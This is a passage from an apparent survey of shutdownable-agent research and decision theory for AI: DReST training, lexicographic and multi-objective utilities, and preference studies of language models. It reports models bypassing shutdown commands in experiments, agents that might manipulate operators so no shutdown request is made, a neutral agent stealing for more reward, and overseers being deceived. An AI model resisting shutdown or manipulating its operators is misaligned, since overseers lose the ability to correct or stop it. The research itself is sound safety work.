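Cullen and colleagues first trained agents in gridworlds, which are small grids with walls, coins and a button that delays shutdown. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested the agents on 200 grids with layouts not used in training. They measured usefulness as the share of coins an agent collected out of those available in a run of the length it chose. The DReST agents scored 11% higher with PPO and 18% higher with A2C than ordinary agents, which were trained only to collect coins. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, and the researchers suspect that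 choosing run lengths at random kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids. The DReST agents also varied the length of their runs, though not perfectly evenly, while the ordinary agents always chose the same length in a given grid.

The team then fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the coin problem. In a separate test, the model could influence a human overseer in a way that made a longer run more likely but lowered its reward for each length of run. A version trained to maximise coins influenced the overseer in 91% of cases, and the DReST version did in 47%.

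A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replaces this experiment with a broader one on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training prompts describe everyday assignments, such as writing a policy memo, and offer a good and a bad result for both a short and a long run. Before training, Qwen gave the long options a probability of 0.995 and Llama 0.79. After training, both probabilities were within about a percentage point of 0.5, and both models almost always avoided the bad results.

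The more important test was whether this would carry over to gambles, which the training prompts did not include. In one example, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. There is a 60% chance of an early shutdown, in which case the draft will score 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, in which case it will score 9. The model can spend effort to cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Shifting the odds this way raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so a maximiser would do it and a neutral agent would not. Over 500 such prompts, Qwen's mean probability of shifting the odds was 0.62 before DReST training and 0.30 after it, while Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which the model was more likely than not to shift the odds fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

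Models this small can show that the method trains the intended behaviour and that the effect extends at least a short way beyond the training prompts. It was not obvious in advance that training a model to choose randomly between definite lengths would make it less willing to give something up for better odds. But a fully neutral agent would do so with probability zero, and 0.30 is well above that. On the control prompts, changing the odds would have improved the result for every length of run, so even a neutral agent should do it. Qwen favoured doing it but Llama remained reluctant, so Llama may have learned in part to avoid anything that affects shutdown. There was also no comparison with the same two models fine-tuned on an ordinary reward, which would have shown how much of the change came from DReST.

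The larger gap is between answering a multiple-choice question and pursuing a project of one's own as an agent. The prompts spell out every probability, and the model gives one answer and stops. POST is meant to be a failsafe for agents with misaligned goals, but these experiments did not instil any. The argument that POST would survive in such agents is still theoretical. It rests on POST being a simple condition that developers can reward accurately, since they can easily observe how long a run lasted.

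### Does a request to shut down change the agent's preferences?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorems give us much reason to expect dangerous resistance. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he considers the case that matters most in arguments about existential risk, where an agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe and someone asks it to stop. Thornley's first theorem describes what the agent prefers before anyone asks. Thorstad compares this with walking a dog that picks up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it than not, but if its owner says "drop it", the dog would rather drop it. Both preferences are real, but the second determines what the dog does after the command.

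A request could change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly, so an agent that cares about the outcome has reason to reconsider. And if the agent cares about respecting people's wishes, ignoring the request is bad in itself, which violates the assumption that the agent does not mind tampering with the button. To predict catastrophic resistance, the argument must therefore also assume that the agent will be so confused about human preferences, or care so little for them, that an emphatic warning won't stop it. Thorstad points out that this assumption is much stronger than the claim that agents will not always do what we want.

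The informal argument from instrumental convergence has a similar gap. Staying in operation helps with almost any single goal, but an agent may have many goals, some of which conflict with resisting shutdown. If one of them is human welfare, resistance that led to a catastrophe would badly set back that goal.

Thornley's best reply is that POST is meant for agents that failed to develop concern for people. To an agent that wants only paperclips, a request to stop is evidence that people dislike its plan, but not that the plan will produce few paperclips. Such an agent lacks the conditional preference that saves the dog's owner. This reply answers Thorstad's objection as far as the design of a failsafe is concerned. But Thorstad is right that the theorems provide no evidence that such agents are likely, since how badly training might fail is an empirical question.

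### The cost of indifference to lifespan

Thorstad also argues that POST makes agents worse at their tasks. For example, a run in a gridworld might last two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more steps and brings a second coin within reach. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, but a DReST agent presses it only half the time. It would still press only half the time if there were a thousand coins beyond the button, so the loss has no upper limit. The official usefulness score does not include this loss because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "useful", and explain that a high score on that measure would require a preference for longer runs.

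Thornley had already given part of an answer in a 2025 paper. The agent chooses randomly between trajectory lengths only when it can choose a length for certain. In real use, where it can't be certain of the length, it follows Neutrality+, which lets it make long-term investments. It can also protect itself. For example, a neutral robot will wait for a gap in the traffic, because a collision would ruin its work without counting as a shutdown.

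But neutrality can still lead an agent to choose badly for its user, as one of Thornley's examples shows. An agent can earn $1 for its user by honest work, with a 1% chance of shutdown at the next step, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of shutdown. If it keeps running, it will earn another $100 either way. A neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in more whether shutdown comes early ($2 rather than $1) or late ($102 rather than $101). Yet the user can expect about $100 from honest work and only about $3 from theft.

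Thornley responds that the agent lets its operators shut it down, so they can retrain it to dislike stealing and try again. An ordinary misaligned agent might not let them do this. The advantage is real when the mistake is a theft of two dollars, but much smaller when a reckless act does lasting harm before anyone can intervene, because shutting the agent down afterwards does not undo the harm.

### How often current models fail to stop

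Whether that drawback is acceptable depends partly on how much AI systems would otherwise resist shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen leading models maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, its rate fell to 2%.

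Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the remaining resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them, which should have given an agent seeking its own survival more cause to resist. At least in this task, the pattern fits confusion about conflicting instructions better than a drive for self-preservation.

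Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested shutdown in more varied settings in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and gave seven newer models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to stop 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time on the three sets of sessions. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on every set, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on one. Without a way to check the request, the rates were mostly much higher. On the set where Qwen had reached 11.7%, its rate rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%.

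Some of these failures look like reasonable caution. On that set, 39% of the responses that failed to stop described the request as suspicious. Others look more like the behaviour that the theorems predict. In sessions recorded from real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, and a common explanation was that the task took priority. On all three sets, models resisted least when they were told that the task was cancelled, as one would expect if they were carrying on in order to finish it. However, a model's stated reason may not be what drove its behaviour.

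Biyani and colleagues stress that the test begins only when the shutdown request arrives. An agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would count as perfectly compliant, so the test can miss agents that make sacrifices to avoid a future shutdown, which is the behavior Neutrality is meant to rule out. The models were also pursuing tasks that a user had given them, so the results do not show how an agent would behave if it had acquired misaligned goals in training.

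A low rate of resistance is also not enough to make an agent both safe and useful. In a further test, the models had no way to check whether shutdown requests were genuine. The data each model read contained 32 hidden, forged requests that it should have ignored. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the more compliant models, stopped for 26 of them, while Qwen, the most resistant, stopped for none.

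## Objectives with several components

An agent that should shut down when told to, and otherwise do its job well, has two objectives. A designer can score them separately instead of forcing them into one number. A vector-valued objective gives every outcome o a list of scores,

u(o) = (u₁(o), u₂(o), …, u_d(o)),

with one score for each of d objectives.

We can predict almost nothing about an agent's behavior from the list of components alone. If one way of driving a taxi scores high on speed and low on safety, we can't tell whether the agent will drive that way until we know how it combines the two scores. Unanimity, the rule behind incomplete preferences, doesn't rank two options when each scores higher on a different component. Other rules rank every pair of options, but agents with identical scores can behave in opposite ways if they use different rules.

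Combining objectives is also different from combining the behaviour they produce. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) imagine a rat that wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece, so it detours to one side. If it wanted the big piece and a small pink one, it would take a different detour. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the big piece, missing both small ones. If the rat combined the goals first, it would plan a route to all three pieces.

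### Four ways to combine two scores

Suppose a self-driving taxi can drive in three ways, which we score for speed and safety, in that order:

- X = (10, 0)
- Y = (4, 4)
- Z = (0, 10)

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, then X gets 10w, Z gets 10(1 − w) and Y gets 4. One of the two weights must be at least a half, so either X or Z always gets 5 or more, and no choice of weights will make the taxi pick Y.

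Under maximin, the agent judges each option by its lowest score. It picks Y, whose lowest score is 4, because X and Z each have a 0. Under a threshold rule, the agent requires a minimum score on one objective and then maximises another. If safety must be at least 3, it again picks Y, the fastest acceptable option. Under a lexicographic ordering that ranks safety first, the agent picks Z, and speed would matter only if two options were equally safe.

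Some of these choices change if the taxi can randomise. An even coin flip between X and Z has average scores of (5, 5), which is better than Y on both counts, so a maximin agent that looks at averages will flip the coin. An agent with the safety threshold can do better still by choosing X 70% of the time and Z 30% of the time, which gives averages of (7, 3).

| Rule, applied to average scores | Choice among X, Y and Z | Choice if it can randomise | Independence | Continuity |
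|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | X or Z, depending on the weights | No gain from randomising | Holds | Holds |
| Maximin | Y | X or Z, 50% each | Fails | Holds |
| Threshold (safety at least 3, then speed) | Y | X 70%, Z 30% | Fails | Fails |
| Lexicographic (safety, then speed) | Z | Z | Holds | Fails |

Maximin and the threshold rule both rank Y above X. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the taxi will have to drive as in Z whatever it chooses. Choosing X then gives averages of (5, 5) and choosing Y gives (2, 7), so both rules rank X above Y. This reversal violates independence, because the added chance of Z is the same for both options.

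Continuity requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The agent prefers the 70/30 mixture, which only just meets the safety threshold, to Y, and prefers Y to X. But adding any further chance of X to the mixture lowers safety below 3, and the agent then prefers Y, so no mixture is exactly as good as Y. The lexicographic agent has the same problem with a slightly faster version of Z, say (1, 10). It prefers this version to Z, but prefers Z if the faster version comes with any chance of X.

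A coin flip between X and Z gives half the passengers the most dangerous ride available. If maximin was meant to protect every passenger, it should apply to each ride, not to the average. X, Z and the coin flip then all score 0, and the taxi picks Y. An agent with several objectives can still fit the standard model, though. This taxi maximises expected utility with the function u(o) = min(u₁(o), u₂(o)), because the lower of a ride's two scores is a single number attached to an outcome.

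Lexicographic agents fall only slightly outside it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, we can always represent them by a list of utilities, comparing their expected values in strict order of priority. If the preferences also satisfy continuity, one utility is enough. Under mild conditions, a lexicographic agent also has a policy that is best from every starting point and prescribes one definite action in each situation. An agent with a threshold may have to randomise, as the taxi did, and its best policy may depend on the starting point.

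### Is one reward number enough?

Reinforcement learning usually gives the agent a single number, the reward, at every step and trains it to maximise the expected total. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising such a reward could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. Silver and colleagues distinguish this claim about abilities from Richard Sutton's older "reward hypothesis" that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one reward. But they also defend the flexibility of a single number, pointing out that it can represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

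Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted combinations exclude compromises like Y, and that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. To see why, suppose safety and speed can each take any value between 0 and 10, and speed matters only when safety is tied. Each safety score would need its own stretch of the number line to hold all the speeds that go with it, and the line doesn't have room for that many separate stretches.

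Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology, since animals have many drives and the value the brain places on food or water changes with hunger and thirst. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) weakens this argument by pointing out that one fixed function can combine many drives, and that if the weights change with hunger, hunger can count as part of the situation. The drives that a single reward cannot capture are those that act as constraints on averages, because they violate independence and continuity in the same way as the taxi's safety threshold. A penalty for each departure from a healthy body temperature would still fit into one reward.

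The practical arguments for separate scores are better. An agent that has learned about speed and safety separately can adapt quickly when its owner changes the weights, whereas an agent that has seen only the total has to learn again. Separate scores also let people inspect the trade-off behind a bad decision and correct it. Silver and colleagues describe an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects and ends up founding a pebble-collecting corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser. But once the weights are fixed, an agent that adds up separate scores makes the same choices as one that receives only the total. Separate scores then help people correct the agent only if it does not resist correction, and Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers.

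Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when one reward is enough. The agent's preferences over histories must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step t in front of two possible futures. This may shrink the difference in value between them by some factor γ(t), but the factor must depend only on the step and not on the futures. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ, between 0 and 1, such that

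u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where t·h is the history that begins with step t and continues with h.

The taxi can violate the fifth axiom without violating the other four. Suppose it wants to maximise the lower of its total speed and total safety over two days. If it drove as in X on Monday, it should drive as in Z on Tuesday, and vice versa, to bring the totals to (10, 10). A reward that depends only on Tuesday's driving can't express this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved more generally that rewards based only on the latest step can't express some tasks, such as taking different actions in two situations when it doesn't matter which action goes with which situation.

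This kind of failure is easy to repair by making the reward depend on the past. In the taxi's case, it is enough for the reward to depend on the running totals. A violation of independence or continuity is more serious, because no utility function then fits the agent's preferences even over complete histories, and giving the reward more information does not help.

Shakerinava and colleagues describe a simple case in which one number per outcome can't represent an agent's preferences. Suppose one outcome is so bad that the agent will never accept any chance of it in exchange for a better result elsewhere. If the agent's preferences otherwise satisfy the axioms, each outcome needs two numbers. Safe outcomes get (0, u′), where u′ is an ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). The agent prefers the option with the higher probability of staying safe. If the probabilities are equal,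 it prefers the one with the higher expected utility from safe outcomes.

The limits of a single reward also affect language models. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that reward models, the networks that learn to score behaviour from human judgements, have generally assumed that a reward for each step can express the task. Developers who want to prioritise some objectives often build that priority into a single number. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for accurate answers, scored from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of at most 0.25 for finding useful material. A fully accurate answer therefore always scores higher than one with zero accuracy. But accuracy has only partial priority, because the bonus can make the less accurate of two answers score higher if their accuracy differs by less than 0.25.

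*EvoIdeator* (2026) shows how a reward meant to prioritize some components can do the opposite. It trains a model to propose scientific ideas and scores them on nine yes-or-no criteria, five of them primary. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets. This formula was meant to stop secondary criteria from diluting the primary ones, but an idea that meets all nine criteria earns 5, while one that fails two primary criteria and meets the rest earns 7.

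### Giving the shutdown instruction strict priority

Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon apply lexicographic utilities to the shutdown problem in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. ("Non-Archimedean" means that some differences in value are infinitely larger than others.) In their model the robot chooses a pair [a, x], where a is either "shut down" or "keep running" and x is what it does about its task. The human has given an instruction, a*. They set three requirements:

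1. If the instruction is to shut down, the robot never prefers to keep running.
2. If the instruction is to keep running, the robot never prefers to shut down.
3. Its preferences about the task do not depend on whether it shuts down, and the other way round.

The third requirement makes the utility additive, so that the value of [a, x] is a number for a plus a number for x. Suppose task results are worth between 0 and 10. Let s be the value of shutting down and r the value of running. For the robot to obey an instruction to shut down even when that gives the worst task result and running gives the best, s must be greater than r + 10. For it to obey an instruction to keep running in the reverse case, r must be greater than s + 10, which can't also be true.

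The way out is to let the value of shutting down depend on the instruction. The robot could get a bonus of 11 for doing as it was told, which outweighs any task result. But if it has two such tasks, up to 20 points are at stake and the bonus is too small. The bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks, which has no upper limit. An infinite bonus would not work either, because infinity plus 3 is no smaller than infinity plus 7, and the robot could no longer tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues therefore put obedience and the task on separate layers:

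u([a, x]) = (1 if a = a*, otherwise 0; value of x).

The robot compares the first entry before the second. It obeys no matter how much work is at stake, and does its task as well as it can without disobeying.

For a known and limited set of tasks, a large enough bonus for shutting down would produce the same choices as the two-layer robot's, as long as the robot is certain what each action will do. Under uncertainty, their choices can differ even with a single task. Unlike the two-layer robot, a robot with a bonus of 11 would raise its risk of failing to shut down by 10 percentage points to gain 2 points on its task, because the added risk lowers its expected bonus by only 1.1 points.

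Training may also fail to produce the top layer. If the examples of human preferences leave out the instruction, the robot will learn to favour whichever option people chose more often, shutting down or continuing to run. Benavoli and colleagues think it is more sensible to build the layer in and learn only the value of the task from data.

The model takes the operator's instruction as given, so it leaves out the robot's influence over that instruction, which is part of the shutdown problem as Thornley defined it. A robot that talks its operator out of pressing the button, and then obeys the instruction to keep running, gets the highest possible score on the top layer. If staying on lets the robot finish more work, the second layer gives it a reason to persuade the operator. Extending the top layer to cover such influence would bring back the difficulty of defining tampering.

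### When a tiny probability decides everything

The standard objection to lexicographic utilities is that the top layer decides almost every choice. The lower layers matter only when options tie exactly on the top layer, which almost never happens in practice because almost any two actions differ at least slightly in how likely they are to lead to a given result. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose highest rule is not to kill. If someone asks it to take the car and fetch a coffee, it may refuse because driving carries a small risk of killing someone. By the same reasoning, it would give up any amount of useful work to reduce that risk by one part in a trillion.

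Benavoli and colleagues reply that a shutdown instruction is much clearer than "do not kill", and that its consequences are easier to prepare for. An aircraft can have a qualified pilot ready to take over when the autopilot switches off, and other systems can move to a safe state. This addresses the worry that shutting down might be dangerous, but doesn't fully solve the problem of small probabilities. A robot that cared about the *probability* of obeying future instructions could always improve it a little, for example by checking its radio link once more, so it might never start making the coffee.

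The reply works better if the top layer evaluates only the robot's present act. When nobody has told the robot to shut down, fetching coffee and tidying the kitchen are equally obedient, so they tie exactly on that layer and the robot chooses between them based on its task. But the top layer then gives the robot no reason to make sure it will still receive or obey instructions tomorrow.

Another reply is to ignore small differences. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an algorithm by Kyle Wray and others that allows each objective some slack. Suppose a robot treats risks as equal if they differ by less than one in a million, and chooses between three plans:

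| Plan | Risk, in millionths | Value of the task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 |
| C | 1.2 | 3 |

When the robot compares two plans at a time, it prefers B to A and C to B, because it treats the risks in each pair as equal and chooses by task performance. But it prefers A to C, because the difference in risk between them is too large to ignore. These preferences are circular, which exposes the robot to a money pump. Measuring slack from the safest available plan avoids the circularity, but then the choice between B and C depends on whether A is also available.

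A fixed limit on total risk would also let the robot fetch the coffee, but it violates independence as well as continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the rules on a route-planning problem in which the direct path crosses an unsafe region. A lexicographic planner goes all the way round the region. A planner with a risk limit above zero may cut through it to shorten the path, and so may one that minimizes path length plus a penalty for risk. The planner with a limit gives no weight to risk below that limit, so it would take on all the risk it is allowed in order to arrive one second earlier.

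## Distributions over utility functions

The taxi and the two-layer robot combine their scores in different ways, but the scores themselves are fixed. Another group of models replaces the fixed utility function with a distribution, in which many possible functions each have a probability. This can mean at least four things. Suppose someone says that a travel assistant has a 70% chance of favouring trains and a 30% chance of favouring planes. The statement could be about:

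- *An observer's uncertainty.* The assistant has one fixed utility function and always books the same way, but the observer does not know which way.
- *Utilities that change between choices.* Over a hundred similar trips, the assistant books about seventy trains and thirty planes.
- *The assistant's own uncertainty.* It wants to book what its user prefers and does not know what that is, so it may ask.
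- *Several values inside the assistant.* Some favour trains and others favour planes, and the booking depends on how the assistant combines them.

An assistant is still an ordinary expected utility maximiser when an observer is uncertain about its utility function. The randomly drawn goals in some theorems about power-seeking are an example of this reading. The other three readings could describe a different kind of agent, but do not always.

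### A fixed average is a single utility function

Suppose the assistant thinks its user probably cares about emissions but may care about speed instead:

| | User cares about emissions (probability 0.7) | User cares about speed (probability 0.3) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 10 | 3 | 7.9 |
| Plane | 2 | 9 | 4.1 |

If the assistant goes by the average, it will book the train every time, exactly like an assistant with a single utility function that gives trains 7.9 and planes 4.1. The same is true in general. Give each function uᵢ a fixed weight pᵢ and define

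ū(o) = Σ pᵢ uᵢ(o).

For any gamble L, the weighted average of the expected utilities is Σ pᵢ E_L(uᵢ) = E_L(ū). An agent that judges options by this average therefore maximises the expected value of a single fixed function, ū. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) points out that, for this reason, reinforcement learning agents can ignore uncertainty about their reward if they cannot learn more about it.

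The weights also mean little unless the utility functions share a common scale. Multiplying every score in the "speed" column by ten would not change which option a user who cares about speed prefers, but it would raise the averages to 16 for the train and 28.4 for the plane, so the assistant would choose the plane.

A distribution over utility functions gives us a new kind of agent only if the agent does something other than average the functions with fixed weights. The weights could vary from one choice to the next, or the agent could combine the functions by another rule. For instance, dropping the weights and requiring all the functions to agree leads back to incomplete preferences. An agent that can learn which function is right is still a maximiser, but it may behave very differently.

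### Utilities redrawn at each choice

In a random utility model, the agent draws a utility for each option afresh at every choice and takes the option with the highest draw. In the version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each option's utility follows a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the draws are independent, the probability that the agent picks A over B is

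P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z.

Suppose the train's utility has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the plane's has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root is then √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the agent takes the train with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If both standard deviations double, the probability falls to Φ(0.5), or about 69%.

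Improving an option makes this agent choose it more often, unlike an agent with a preference gap as wide as that of Thornley's POST agents. Suppose two options have equal means and the square root in the formula is 1. Raising one mean by 0.05 increases that option's share of choices from 50% to 52%, and raising it by 2 increases the share to about 98%. A POST agent choosing between a short life and a long one would keep choosing at random however large the improvement. But a test that uses only small improvements would need thousands of trials to distinguish 52% from 50%.

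Thurstone's formula also assumes more order than the phrase "distribution over utility functions" suggests. The agent picks A more often than B exactly when A has the higher mean, so its majority choices can never form a cycle. An agent that redraws a whole ranking each time can produce one. Suppose it draws one of these three with equal probability:

- train, plane, bus
- plane, bus, train
- bus, train, plane

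Each utility function the agent draws ranks the three options consistently. Yet over many choices the agent picks the train over the plane, the plane over the bus, and the bus over the train, each two-thirds of the time. Majority voting on a company board can produce the same kind of cycle. No assignment of means to the three options fits this pattern. If Thurstone's formula does fit an agent's choices well, the natural interpretation is that the agent has one stable order with noise added, which is close to the original picture of a single utility function.

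### Forced choices by language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted Thurstone's formula to the choices of 23 language models. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question, presented the options in both orders and averaged the answers. They then estimated the means and standard deviations from some pairs and used them to predict the models' choices on others.

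The predictions improved as models became more capable. In a later version of the paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.76 between the accuracy of the fitted utilities and the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The utilities predicted GPT-4o's choices with 92% accuracy, compared with 50% for a simulated model that answered at random. Preference cycles among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models.

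Mazeika and colleagues also tested gambles. The larger the model, the closer a gamble's utility came to the average utility of its prizes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. In larger models, they could also estimate an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity. This gives some support to the claim that something inside the system scores outcomes, but it does not show that the score drives the choice. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

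In the forced choices, even leading models sometimes answered "A" whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference, because counting it as a 50% preference makes the utilities fit better. But a model with a preference gap might answer the same way. They also treat greater confidence as a sign of more complete preferences, though an agent that is exactly indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences and the lowest possible confidence.

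The study's most striking claim is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers inferred this without explicitly asking the model to make that trade. They estimated its utility for various numbers of lives in each country, fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln(N) + b for each, and found the numbers of lives at which the two curves were equally high. Because the curves are logarithmic, a modest difference in height produces a large ratio of lives. If both curves have a = 1, a difference of 2.3 in b gives a ratio of ten to one; if both have a = 0.5, a difference of 1.15 is enough. The ratio may still reflect a real bias, but its size depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

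### Do the preferences extend to better and worse versions?

A utility function can fit a fixed list of outcomes without predicting what the model will do when one of them improves. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 "ladders". Each began with a statement from the earlier study. Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote three worse and three better versions of it by changing a single property. They kept only ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, could reliably recover.

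The tested models then compared each of the seven steps with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model preferred each step to one comparison statement. A curve counts as fully ordered if it never falls. If a model picks the fourth step 50% of the time and the better fifth step only 48%, the curve is not fully ordered.

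The table gives results for the six models the team tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The last two columns show how many curves had a statistically significant trend across the seven steps.

| Model | Fully ordered, no reasoning | Fully ordered, reasoning | Significant trend, no reasoning | Significant trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
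| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Order did not improve steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-size GPT-5.4 in both conditions. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0% without reasoning, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a great deal, helped Opus and Nemotron slightly, and made GLM-4.5 worse.

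When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99% of the time, although fewer than half of its curves were fully ordered.

The size of the reasoning effect is harder to interpret, because a flat curve also counts as fully ordered. A model passes if it prefers the comparison statement to all seven steps, even though it has shown no sensitivity to the improvements. The average curve for Opus, the top scorer, was notably flat. In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant trend, so some of the gain in order may come from flatter curves.

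The measure can also be too strict, since one tiny dip fails a whole curve. A version of GLM-4.5 with no assistant training had only 10.1% of its curves fully ordered, yet smooth, steady trends fitted its choices about as well as they fitted the best models' choices. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for models to tell apart. They also found less order on religion and personal freedom than on life and species, and suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. Those three categories contain one, three and four ladders, too few to support much of a conclusion.

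Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all deliberate randomness from their output, and the models mostly gave the same answer each time they saw a pair. Their answers changed when the wording or the comparison was new. The reversals therefore do not seem to come from utilities redrawn at each choice. If a model's utilities vary, they seem to vary with the context more than from moment to moment.

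### Choices between portfolios

One way in which language models choose fits a random utility model exactly. Before producing each word or part of a word, called a token, the model gives a numerical score to every token in its vocabulary. If token i has score uᵢ, the model produces it with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where τ is the temperature. If "A" scores one point more than "B" and no other token matters, the model answers "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this rule is equivalent to adding independent random noise of a particular shape to every score and picking the highest total.

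The equivalence holds for any model that samples its output in this way, whatever it has learned. Within a single prompt, it is therefore no more informative about motivation than Shah's recipe for turning any policy into a utility maximiser. Checking whether the scores stay consistent between prompts would be more informative.

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. After correcting for the order of the options, they found that every model favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative. Preferences over three portfolios were transitive in at least 95% of cases for every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, for which the figure was 86%.

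Adding an irrelevant option, a third portfolio worse than both of the others, had a larger effect and often changed the odds between the original two. On a scale where 1 means no change and 0.5 means a threefold change in the odds, the models' averages ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4. Several models also consistently preferred one label when the two portfolios were identical. That is harmless in itself, but a similar bias could decide a choice between portfolios that are almost equally good.

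All twelve models were averse to risk, though to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster estimated this with the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is now the expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation, and a larger β means greater aversion to risk. Take a safe portfolio with a return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one with 10 and 35. With the estimate for Qwen 3 8B, β = 0.0031, the safe portfolio scores 4.6 and the risky one 5.9. With the estimate for Ministral 3 8B, β = 0.0114, they score 3.6 and −5.1, so the choice reverses. Buchanan and Foster could also train a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, which suggests that developers can at least set a narrow preference of this kind.

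These tests used single-token answers, which left no room for reasoning. Together with the ladders, they support a fairly stable ranking within a narrow domain, but the strengths of preference vary with the presentation. Both a single fixed utility function and a family of functions, where which one applies depends on the context, are useful approximations of this pattern.

### The off-switch game

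Uncertainty about the objective is different because the agent may be able to resolve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human values. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the plan is worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. The human knows which. The robot's options then have these expected values:

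- Carrying out the plan: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Letting the human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

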